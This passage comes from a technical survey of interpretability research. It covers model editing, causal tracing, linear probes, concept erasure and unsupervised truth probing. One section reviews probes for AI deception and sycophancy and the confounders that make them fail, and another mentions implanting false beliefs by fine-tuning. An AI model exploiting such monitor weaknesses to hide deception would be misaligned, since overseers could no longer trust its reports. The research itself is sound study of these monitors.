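Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it has the same input and goal as causal tracing. "Does Localization Inform Editing?" tests each problem with ROME, with MEMIT, and with fine-tuning of one layer or five. The table gives the share of variation in rewrite scores that the regressions explained for two of these methods.

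| Editing problem | ROME: layer only | ROME: layer and tracing | Fine-tuning five layers: layer only | Fine-tuning five layers: layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Tracing Reversal | 0.294 | 0.310 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Fact Erasure | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| Fact Amplification | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.424 | 0.436 |
| Fact Forcing | 0.422 | 0.425 | 0.634 | 0.666 |

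Tracing helped most for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning of five layers, where the gain was 3.2 percentage points. Even there, always choosing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. The figures for erasure are perhaps the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should help most when removing it.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. Information about a subject accumulates over the layers, and an edit at one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. They admit this is odd, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and freely reordering a transformer's layers damages it. They still think causal tracing is informative about where activations carry a fact, and it helped identify the subject's last token as the best place to edit. In their view, where information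 is carried and where best to intervene are separate questions, and an answer to one may not be evidence about the other.

### How an edit can succeed where the fact is not stored

An edit can change a model's answer even if the edited layer never stored the original fact. As an invented example, suppose an early layer adds one unit of "Paris" to the residual stream whenever the subject is the Eiffel Tower, a later layer adds nothing about the tower's location, and the model answers with whichever city has the largest total. A researcher edits the later layer to add three units of "Rome" for this subject. The model now answers "Rome", even when the question is paraphrased, and its answers about the Colosseum don't change. The edit passes every test in the ROME experiments, although the early layer still adds "Paris".

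An edit of this kind can work in any layer where neuron activations distinguish the subject from others and later layers will act on what the edit adds. Makelov and colleagues argue that most MLPs in the middle of a model meet both conditions, whatever their normal role. They show that in GPT-2 XL a ROME edit has roughly the same effect as an intervention on one direction of the neuron activations, of the kind that can activate a dormant pathway. The intervention distinguishes the subject largely by activity that did not affect the original matrix's output. When they removed the part of the intervention that relied on this activity, rewrite scores fell below 0.001. This gives a mechanical reason to expect what Hase and colleagues observed.

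One safeguard is to compare edits at the chosen location with edits at random ones. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that even this comparison can mislead, using truthfulness rather than a single fact as its example. Following earlier work, Wang and Veitch trained probes on every attention head of Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and selected the 16 heads out of 1,024 that best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction to the activations of those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. The difference was statistically significant (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

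But the directions came from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe was also likely to get a poor direction. Wang and Veitch instead trained directions to make truthful answers more likely, looking for the best possible intervention at each set of heads. Intervening on the selected heads then worked about as well as an intervention trained with access to every head, and so did intervening on random heads. They also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time and found five that each worked as well, none of which had high probe accuracy.

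A successful edit thus shows that changing one part of the network is enough to change the output when the rest is left as it is. To claim that the fact was stored in that part, a researcher also needs evidence about the rest of the network, for example that the old answer no longer exists there in a form the model can use.

### Locating the mechanism before editing

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) collected evidence of this kind in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, and found that edits based on it often did no better than updating the whole model. They argue that this is because methods that measure only the output tend to select components that extract an answer and format it. Editing these components blocks one route to the fact but leaves the fact itself in the residual stream.

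They looked instead for the earlier stage at which MLPs retrieve a subject's properties. One of their datasets listed 1,567 athletes who each play one of three sports. They trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations and selected the layers where accuracy rose rapidly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so they first found the components that write the answer directly to the output, then the MLPs that contribute most through those components.

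They fine-tuned the selected components in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and compared the results with edits guided by causal tracing, edits to random components and edits to the whole model. Most of the localized edits were allowed to change the same number of weights. In the main task, they assigned a false sport to each of 16 or 64 athletes, then tested the models in three ways.

The first test put the question in a multiple-choice format that the edit had not used. The models edited at the lookup stage chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than any others.

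For the second test, they retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then asked it about the other half. Models edited at locations found by causal tracing recovered as much as 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten sports, compared with about 20 per cent for models edited at the lookup stage.

The third test trained probes on athletes whose facts had not been edited, then applied them to the edited ones. After edits guided by tracing, the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly, like the early layer that keeps supplying "Paris". After edits at the lookup stage, the probes detected the new sport in earlier layers and more consistently. This test is slightly circular because similar probes had helped choose which layers to edit, but the other two tests don't depend on probes.

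The advantage was smaller in other tests. When the task was to move every player of one sport to golf, most locations did about equally well. On CounterFact, the lookup edits were again the most robust to multiple-choice questions, but relearning recovered too little from any of the models to separate them. The method also requires more prior knowledge than causal tracing. The researchers had to know the possible answers to train the probes, and they had to start from an account of factual recall from earlier work.

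Guo and colleagues present their results as a qualification of Hase and colleagues' conclusion, and the two are compatible. Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit produces the new answer, and an edit almost anywhere can do that. Guo and colleagues found that the edit's location did affect whether the old answer remains. This is better evidence that the lookup layers supply the fact than a successful edit alone, but it only compares candidate locations and doesn't show that those layers are the only source.

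### Implied facts

Changing a fact should also change whatever follows from it, but a ROME edit doesn't carry over even to the same fact stated in reverse. Meng and colleagues noted in 2022 that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits. MEMIT has the same limitation, so after editing the fact that Tim Cook is CEO of Apple, a separate edit is needed to change the answer to who Apple's CEO is.

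Another simple test is to negate the question. If an edit has really inserted the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model should rarely answer "Rome" when asked where the tower is not. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edits with such negated questions. Based on the results, the paper attributes most of the apparent success of current methods to shortcuts that push the model towards the target words regardless of what the question means.

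ROME and its successors link one subject to one new object, and some facts do not fit that format. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply models believe implanted facts, inserts claims with several connected parts. It therefore tests not only AlphaEdit, a recent editing method, but also fine-tuning on synthetic documents that all treat the claim as true, such as invented news articles and textbook passages. Fine-tuning this way does not locate where the fact is stored, and it too has a leakage problem, because without extra precautions the model brought up the implanted fact in response to unrelated questions.

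### Realistic generation

Most of the high scores in the editing literature come from tests that help the model. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main kinds of help. In teacher forcing, the test supplies the correct preceding tokens at every step, so an early mistake doesn't carry into the rest of the answer. The test also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model would have written after that.

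To measure the difference, they built a set of 19,249 ordinary questions. For each question a model got wrong, they edited the original model to correct the answer, then let it answer freely and had another language model judge the result. Six editing methods averaged 38.5 per cent on Llama-2-7b-chat, against roughly 96 per cent in conventional tests. Scores ranged from 1.2 per cent for GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate module, to 61.1 per cent for a form of fine-tuning. A refined version of ROME scored 58.5 per cent and MEMIT 55.2.

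Cutting off the output inflated ROME's score more than teacher forcing did. In Llama-3-8b, with a bare question as the prompt, the judge accepted 95.4 per cent of ROME's answers when the test cut them to the right length, but only 47.8 per cent when the model's output ran until it stopped on its own. One edited model correctly named the first Nobel laureate in physics and then kept repeating the name. Another answered "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Some of these failures are better described as damage to the model's ability to end an answer than as a failure to insert the fact, but a user would see a bad answer either way.

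Testing has improved only partly since then. *HoReN* (2026), which proposes a method for long sequences of edits, lets the model generate from its own previous tokens but still fixes the output at the length of the correct answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a related problem in models that fill in text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Individual words of a new answer often appeared in the output without the complete answer, so a test that scores each word separately would overstate how well the edit worked.

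### Many edits in sequence

Anyone maintaining a model would need to edit it repeatedly. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) gives two reasons why this is harder than making one edit: small unintended changes accumulate, and later edits interfere with earlier ones. Both appear in the worked example. The first edit, with C as the identity, changed the value returned for the key (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). A second rank-one edit can restore that value, but the original subject's key then returns (0.36, 0.64) instead of (0, 1), so fixing the side effect undoes 36 per cent of the first edit.

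*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) documented the same problem in GPT-J. As edits accumulated, ROME and MEMIT increasingly altered neighbouring facts and lost earlier edits, although ROME lost almost three times as many as MEMIT. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time and let the models answer freely, ROME's success rate was 0.1 per cent in all three of their models and MEMIT's was at most 0.2 per cent. Fine-tuning kept 40.5 per cent of its edits on average but destroyed most of the unrelated knowledge the researchers tested. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in a single batch, but no method they tried in batches reached a 30 per cent success rate at 1,000 edits.

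Shorter sequences of edits are less destructive. Guo and colleagues found that edits were slightly more robust to multiple-choice questions when 64 facts were inserted in four rounds of 16 rather than all together. Newer methods also keep working through more edits. AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that should not affect the knowledge it is meant to preserve. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a test on medical knowledge, AlphaEdit still performed moderately well after 100 successive edits, while MEMIT's performance declined rapidly.

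A sequence of edits that appears harmless may still have changed something that nobody measured. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) examined how edited models choose between their stored knowledge and a retrieved document, using facts that the edits had not touched. In its clearest case, a model had the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after 1,000 edits as before, but its errors in judging which source to rely on had increased twentyfold compared with a random weight change of the same size. The usual checks on the edited fact, its paraphrases and its neighbours could not have revealed this, because they measure whether particular answers are right, while the edits had altered how the model decides between answers.

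## Training probes to detect a concept that has been labelled

Locating and editing begin with a single fact, but researchers often want to detect something more general, such as whether a request is harmful or a model is lying. For this they usually train a probe on the model's activations for labelled examples, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

### From labels to a direction

The standard probe is a logistic regression, which gives an activation *x* the probability

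p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

of containing the concept. The vector *w* has one weight for each dimension and *b* is a constant. Fitting chooses them to minimise the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −Σ [y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))]

where *y* is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others. Each step of the fitting moves *w* in proportion to the sum of (y − p(x))x. Examples that the probe already classifies confidently therefore hardly count, and those near the boundary largely settle the direction.

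The difference in means needs no fitting:

d = (mean of x where y = 1) − (mean of x where y = 0)

Here every example in a group counts equally. To classify a new activation, a researcher computes d · x and checks whether the result is above or below the value halfway between the two means.

The invented layer with two neurons shows how much this can matter. French has the direction u = (1, 0) there and contract wording has v = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that three quarters of the French examples are contracts, but only one quarter of the others. The French mean is u + 0.75v = (1.45, 0.6), the other mean is 0.25v = (0.15, 0.2), and the difference is

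d = u + 0.5v = (1.3, 0.4)

A third of the combined weight on the two features goes to the contract feature, even though nobody labelled contracts. The probe still classifies all its training data correctly. The threshold is 1.2, with French prose (1.3) and French contracts (2.4) above it and English prose (0) and English contracts (1.1) below. But an English contract with slightly heavier legal wording, at strength 1.2 instead of 1, scores 1.32, so the probe misclassifies it as French.

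If trained long enough, logistic regression approaches the direction found earlier, (0.8, −0.6), which ignores contract wording. It can do this only because the data include French prose and English contracts. If the French examples were all contracts and the English examples were all prose, the training data would consist of two points, (1.6, 0.8) and (0, 0), and both methods would return the direction of u + v. French prose and English contracts would then land on the boundary. A better algorithm couldn't fix this, because the missing information is only in texts where French and contract wording occur separately.

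### Could the probe have learned the task by itself?

A probe's accuracy depends on both the activations and what the probe can learn from its labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to separate the two. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using the 45 tags of a standard collection of annotated news text. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

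Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task, but it could memorise almost any set of labels. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only a tenth of a point.

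Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to extract from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to random tags as a comparison because they don't resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control gives it the same tag in every context, so the best model for the control task only memorises each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations, which accounts for the effort of learning the task as well as the final accuracy.

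Later work has kept the idea of a control but changed its design. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The paper scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so they had detected more than position.

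### Erasing the concept and measuring the effect

A selective probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, in the three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues built, the first unit copies the input, so a probe on it would recover the input perfectly even though the unit has no effect on the output.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a concept by removing it from the model's activations. They trained a linear probe to detect the concept, deleted the directions the probe used, and repeated this with new probes until none did more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. Deleting any directions can harm the model's predictions, so for comparison they also tested the effect of deleting the same number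 of random directions.

Before any deletion, the model predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly. The table shows its accuracy afterwards. All figures are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the commonest label | Directions deleted | Word prediction after erasing the property | Word prediction after deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
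| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 11.44 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.50 | 13.22 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.34 | 31.76 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entity | 93.53 | 86.09 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 59.25 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 58.51 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

The clearest positive result is for coarse parts of speech. Erasing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, while the random deletions lowered it by fewer than five. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the erased tags again and retrained the output layer, accuracy recovered fully. The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because erasing them required removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy almost as much.

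Probe accuracy can be a misleading guide to whether a model uses a property. A probe detected the ends of phrases in BERT far better than guessing, yet erasing this information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the effect of erasure. However, these results come from inputs in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.71 to 56.19 per cent, slightly more than random deletions, which lowered it to 57.27 per cent.

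Repeated probing removes more than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023), whose name stands for least-squares concept erasure, replaces it with a single formula. It rests on a theorem: no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy, exactly when every class has the same mean activation. For a concept that is either present or absent, erasing it linearly therefore means closing the gap *d* between the two means. The smallest change that does so, in the least-squares sense, is

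r(x) = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

where μ is the mean of all the activations and Σ their covariance matrix (assumed here to have an inverse), which records how the dimensions vary together. *LEACE* also applies the formula at every layer in turn, so that later layers can't restore the concept from what is left.

With equal numbers of French and other texts, the formula moves every French text in the toy by −0.5d and every other text by +0.5d. The results all lie on one line:

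- French prose moves to 0.5u − 0.25v.
- English prose moves to 0.5u + 0.25v.
- French contracts move to 0.5u + 0.75v.
- English contracts move to 0.5u + 1.25v.

The two means are now equal, but the erasure has also changed how strongly the model represents contract wording in every text. If the model's output then changes, the change to contract wording may be the cause. A confounded label therefore makes both the probe and the erasure test unreliable.

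Information about French also remains. The four groups alternate along the line, so a non-linear classifier could still identify every French text. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) tests erased representations with non-linear classifiers for this reason. It adds that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUROC, when the class means are equal. In the toy example, the position along the line has an AUROC of 0.56, and a cut-off at 0.5v classifies three quarters of the texts correctly. If a model performs as well after linear erasure as before, it may not depend on the concept, or it may be using the information that remains.

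### Five hundred concepts from a list

Training a probe takes so little time and data that researchers can repeat it for hundreds of concepts. The largest recent effort is *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) by Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues, which *Science* published in February 2026. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, they searched for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, kinds of expert, personas and fondness for particular places. Extracting each concept took less than a minute on a single graphics processor and required fewer than 500 examples, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*.

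Their method, the Recursive Feature Machine, starts by fitting a non-linear predictor *f* that gives similar answers for activations that lie close together. It then computes how *f* changes as each training activation moves, and averages the result into a matrix:

M = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. The method uses M to redefine distance, giving more weight to directions the predictor depends on, then refits *f* and repeats. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of M. If *f* were linear with weights *w*, the gradient would be *w* everywhere and the concept vector would lie along *w*, as in an ordinary probe.

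The labels come from the prompts. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) followed the same procedure. They took 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it", and asked the model for its thoughts on each. Half of the prompts began with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". Computing the difference in means requires knowing which prompts carry the instruction, although they class it as an unsupervised method.

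In this design, every positive example contains an instruction and no negative example does, so the vector for a fear of marriage could partly represent being told to play a role. Steering partly guards against this confounder. The researchers added the vector to the activations and judged whether the responses expressed the concept. A vector for role-play in general would be unlikely to make the responses express a fear of marriage.

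The *Science* paper took activations from a formatting marker near the end of the prompt. When Davarmanesh and colleagues used the same token in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the original choices worked for 49.3 per cent of the concepts by this test. They could steer only about a tenth of the fears from that marker, but three quarters from a marker two tokens earlier. The earlier marker worked for 72.5 per cent of moods, compared with 99 per cent for the later one. Choosing the token with the most attention to the instruction at each layer raised the overall figure to 78.2 per cent, and further changes to the labels and the choice of layers raised it to about 95 per cent. Failing to find a named concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

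Beaglehole and colleagues also used the vectors for detection, combining the outputs of probes at many layers. They measured F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the best probes scored 0.754 on detecting toxic conversations, while the same model scored 0.588 when asked directly. The gain was much smaller for distinguishing truthful from untruthful answers, 0.909 against 0.892. Recursive Feature Machines did not consistently outperform other methods at detection, and the 0.754 came from linear regression. Recursive Feature Machines had a clearer advantage in steering, for example in making a model translate Python into JavaScript.

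It is surprising, as the paper remarks, that detection directions can steer a model at all. In the toy example, the direction (0.8, −0.6) detects French perfectly, but it equals 1.25u − 0.75v, so adding it to an activation would add French and also remove contract wording.

### Probes for lies and deception

Deception is the concept researchers would most like to probe reliably, but confounders are hard to avoid. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed linear probes for deceptive behaviour, including behaviour that involves no direct lie. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues report in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) that later tests found these probes can fail to generalise. They also ran their own tests on eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception.

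Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer factual questions, once as the default assistant and once in a persona that rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a party member from Orwell's *1984*. They checked the resulting 8,916 responses by hand. Whether the flat-earther is lying depends on the definition, and they count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. A probe that follows the persona's beliefs fails by this standard, though someone studying role-play might want such a probe.

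In this dataset, every false answer follows a system prompt (a standing instruction) that sets up a persona, and no true answer does, so a probe can predict the label from the prompt alone. The same is true of some of the earlier probes' training data. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also made a second version of the dataset, in which the true and false answers follow the same persona prompt. Many of the probes failed, especially on this second version.

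To find out why, they built three more datasets, each of which sets truth against something that usually goes along with it:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt shows earlier questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so that a false answer becomes more likely than a true one.
- **The persona's belief.** The system prompt describes someone who privately believes, say, that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
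- **Compliance.** The model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. They were all linear and differed mainly in their training data, which suggests that the data caused the failures. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts together with answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three tests. That is encouraging, but the same researchers chose both the confounders and the remedy, so a fourth confounder that they didn't think of could still affect the new probe's results.

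### When the data shift

A confounder does little damage until the probe is used on data where the confounder and the concept no longer occur together. Several results from 2026 suggest that this happens often. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, had an AUROC of only 63.0 (guessing gives 50) on the easier school problems of GSM8K, although the model and the subject were the same.

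To fix this, that paper describes each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples instead of by its raw coordinates. This raised the score on the school problems to 75.3 but made almost no difference on average on another task (77.9 against 78.3). *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) first reduces the activations to a few directions that separate contrasting personas, such as deceptive and honest ones. Across ten datasets, probes for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) generalised better when trained on these directions than on the full activations. Both methods discard much of the information in the activations, presumably including some of the confounders.

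Some probes still work after a shift without such help. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies cases in which a model mixes up which person in a text has which obligation. In all six models tested, a probe fitted once detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did, by a mean of 0.100, whether the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of competing information. The task stayed the same, so this was an easier test than applying a deception probe to a new kind of deception.

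High accuracy on new data can also be misleading. A probe for harmful requests may be responding to words like "bomb", which a classifier could find in the text without looking inside the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) therefore argues for comparing any new probe with a text-only classifier, on prompts whose wording does not reveal the label.

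### Concepts that have no label

Researchers can still learn unexpected things from a probe. It can find a named concept in an unlikely place, as with the phrase boundaries that BERT encoded but did not need for predicting a visible word. Its mistakes can also expose a confounded label. Someone who reads the English texts that the French probe wrongly flags may well notice that they are contracts. But the probe returns only a score, so the reader has to think of contracts as the explanation. Von Klinski and colleagues likewise had to think of compliance before they could build a dataset to test for it.

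Radhakrishnan told MIT News that unsupervised methods are like fishing with a big net for one species, whereas his team is "going in with bait for the right species of fish". The targeted approach is quicker when someone already knows which concept to look for. However, the 512 concepts all came from a list that people had drawn up, and adding more names to it would reveal an unnamed concept only if one of them happened to fit.

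Better experimental design doesn't remove this limit. When contracts are equally common in both groups, the difference in means is exactly u. The French probe still gives an English contract a score of 0.6 because u and v overlap, but the researcher can't tell from that score that contracts are a separate concept.

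## Probing for truth without labels

Anyone who reads French can label a text as French, but a researcher probing for truth may not know which statements are true. Human labels can also contain mistakes, which a probe trained on them may learn to reproduce. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing the labels with the logical constraint that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. The researcher still decides which concept to look for, but doesn't have to say which statements are true.

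### Contrast-Consistent Search

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has four steps.

1. Write each question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token.
3. Subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" activations. Without this normalisation, the most obvious difference between the two texts would be the word at the end.
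4. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", by minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the second term, the confidence loss, is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero. For example, if p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

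To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the example this gives 0.85, which counts as "yes". But a probe that gets every answer backwards can have just as low a loss, so someone has to decide which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues suggested that conjunctions of statements could settle this without labels, but in their tests they used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

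The experiments covered six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and general questions. On average, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7 per cent. These averages leave out one model, T0, which had seen most of the datasets in training. CCS was also less sensitive than direct questioning to the wording of the prompt. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent on other datasets.

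The most relevant test for detecting falsehoods put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of direct answers from the model UnifiedQA from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' answers, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop, and the result does not establish that the model knew better than it said. Burns and colleagues did not test models that were actively lying.

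### A perfect probe for any yes-or-no property

CCS depends on the claim that few features other than truth satisfy the constraint, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of a question satisfies it.

Take any such property, for example whether the question has an even number of letters. Let *h* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and define a probe by

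p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The two probabilities always sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always zero, so the confidence loss is zero too. This probe has the lowest possible loss even though it answers every question according to the number of letters in the question. A second theorem shows that any probe can be turned into one that gives arbitrary answers with the same loss, provided the confidence term treats probabilities near zero and near one alike.

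The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, as with the unrestricted maps in causal alignment. A linear probe may well be unable to count letters. But the constraint alone gives no reason to expect a probe to track truth, so any tendency to do so must come from the model, the prompts or the training procedure.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which property CCS finds in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The CCS probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

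In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This does not prove that they had found a representation of her beliefs because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the proposed answer.

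"Banana" affects the probe even though it appears in both texts of a pair and should cancel out. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that a model may also represent combinations of features, such as "ends in Banana *and* proposes positive", which differ within the pair. An invented example with three coordinates shows how this misleads the probe. The first coordinate is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, the second records the random word, and the third records the combination of the word with the proposed answer.

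| Review and added word | Text proposing "positive" | Text proposing "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, Banana | (1, 1, 3) | (−1, 1, −3) |
| Negative, Banana | (−1, 1, 3) | (1, 1, −3) |
| Positive, Shed | (1, −1, −3) | (−1, −1, 3) |
| Negative, Shed | (−1, −1, −3) | (1, −1, 3) |

Each column averages to zero, so CCS's normalisation changes nothing. Within a pair, the second coordinate cancels as expected, but the first, truth, differs by 2 and the third by 6, and both of these satisfy the constraint. A probe with weights of length one has a loss of 0.072 if it reads the truth coordinate and 0.002 if it reads the third, because larger readings produce more confident probabilities. Training therefore favours the third coordinate, which sorts the reviews by their added word.

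### Why principal components do nearly as well

The example also suggests a simpler method. Burns and colleagues subtracted one normalised activation in each pair from the other and took the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. This method ignores the logical constraint, yet its accuracy was 70.1 per cent, compared with 71.2 for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than would be expected from their accuracies alone.

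Laurito and colleagues' analysis explains the similarity. Let *X* and *Y* be the readings of the two texts in a pair along some direction. Normalisation makes both average zero, so

variance of (X − Y) = mean of X² + mean of Y² − 2 × mean of XY

The squared terms are large when the readings are far from zero, which is what the confidence loss rewards. The last term adds to the variance when the two readings have opposite signs, which is what the consistency loss rewards. Maximising the variance therefore has much the same effect as minimising the CCS loss.

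In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested each part of the loss separately on five datasets where CCS worked well in a Llama 2 model. Mean accuracy was between 81 and 100 per cent with only the confidence loss, but between 60 and 70 per cent with only the consistency loss, which was supposed to identify truth. They found that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions along which activations vary a lot. Much of the method's success therefore comes from well-chosen pairs, in which truth is often one of the biggest differences left after normalisation.

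But the direction along which activations vary most doesn't always track truth. When Schouten and Bloem took activations from the full stop after the answer instead of the answer itself, the first principal component scored between 51 and 56 per cent on three datasets where CCS typically scored 92 to 98. The second component tracked truth on two of these datasets, and the fourth did on the third.

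They therefore proposed looking for the direction along which the two readings have the most negative average product, which keeps only the last term of the formula. Suppose that along one direction, one reading is always 1 and the other −1, in either order, while along another direction the two readings are unrelated and each has a variance of 3. The differences have a variance of 4 along the first direction and 6 along the second, so principal component analysis returns the second. The average products are −1 and 0, so the new method returns the first. The new method has an exact solution that doesn't depend on random starting values, and it matched CCS almost exactly on the datasets where CCS was reliable.

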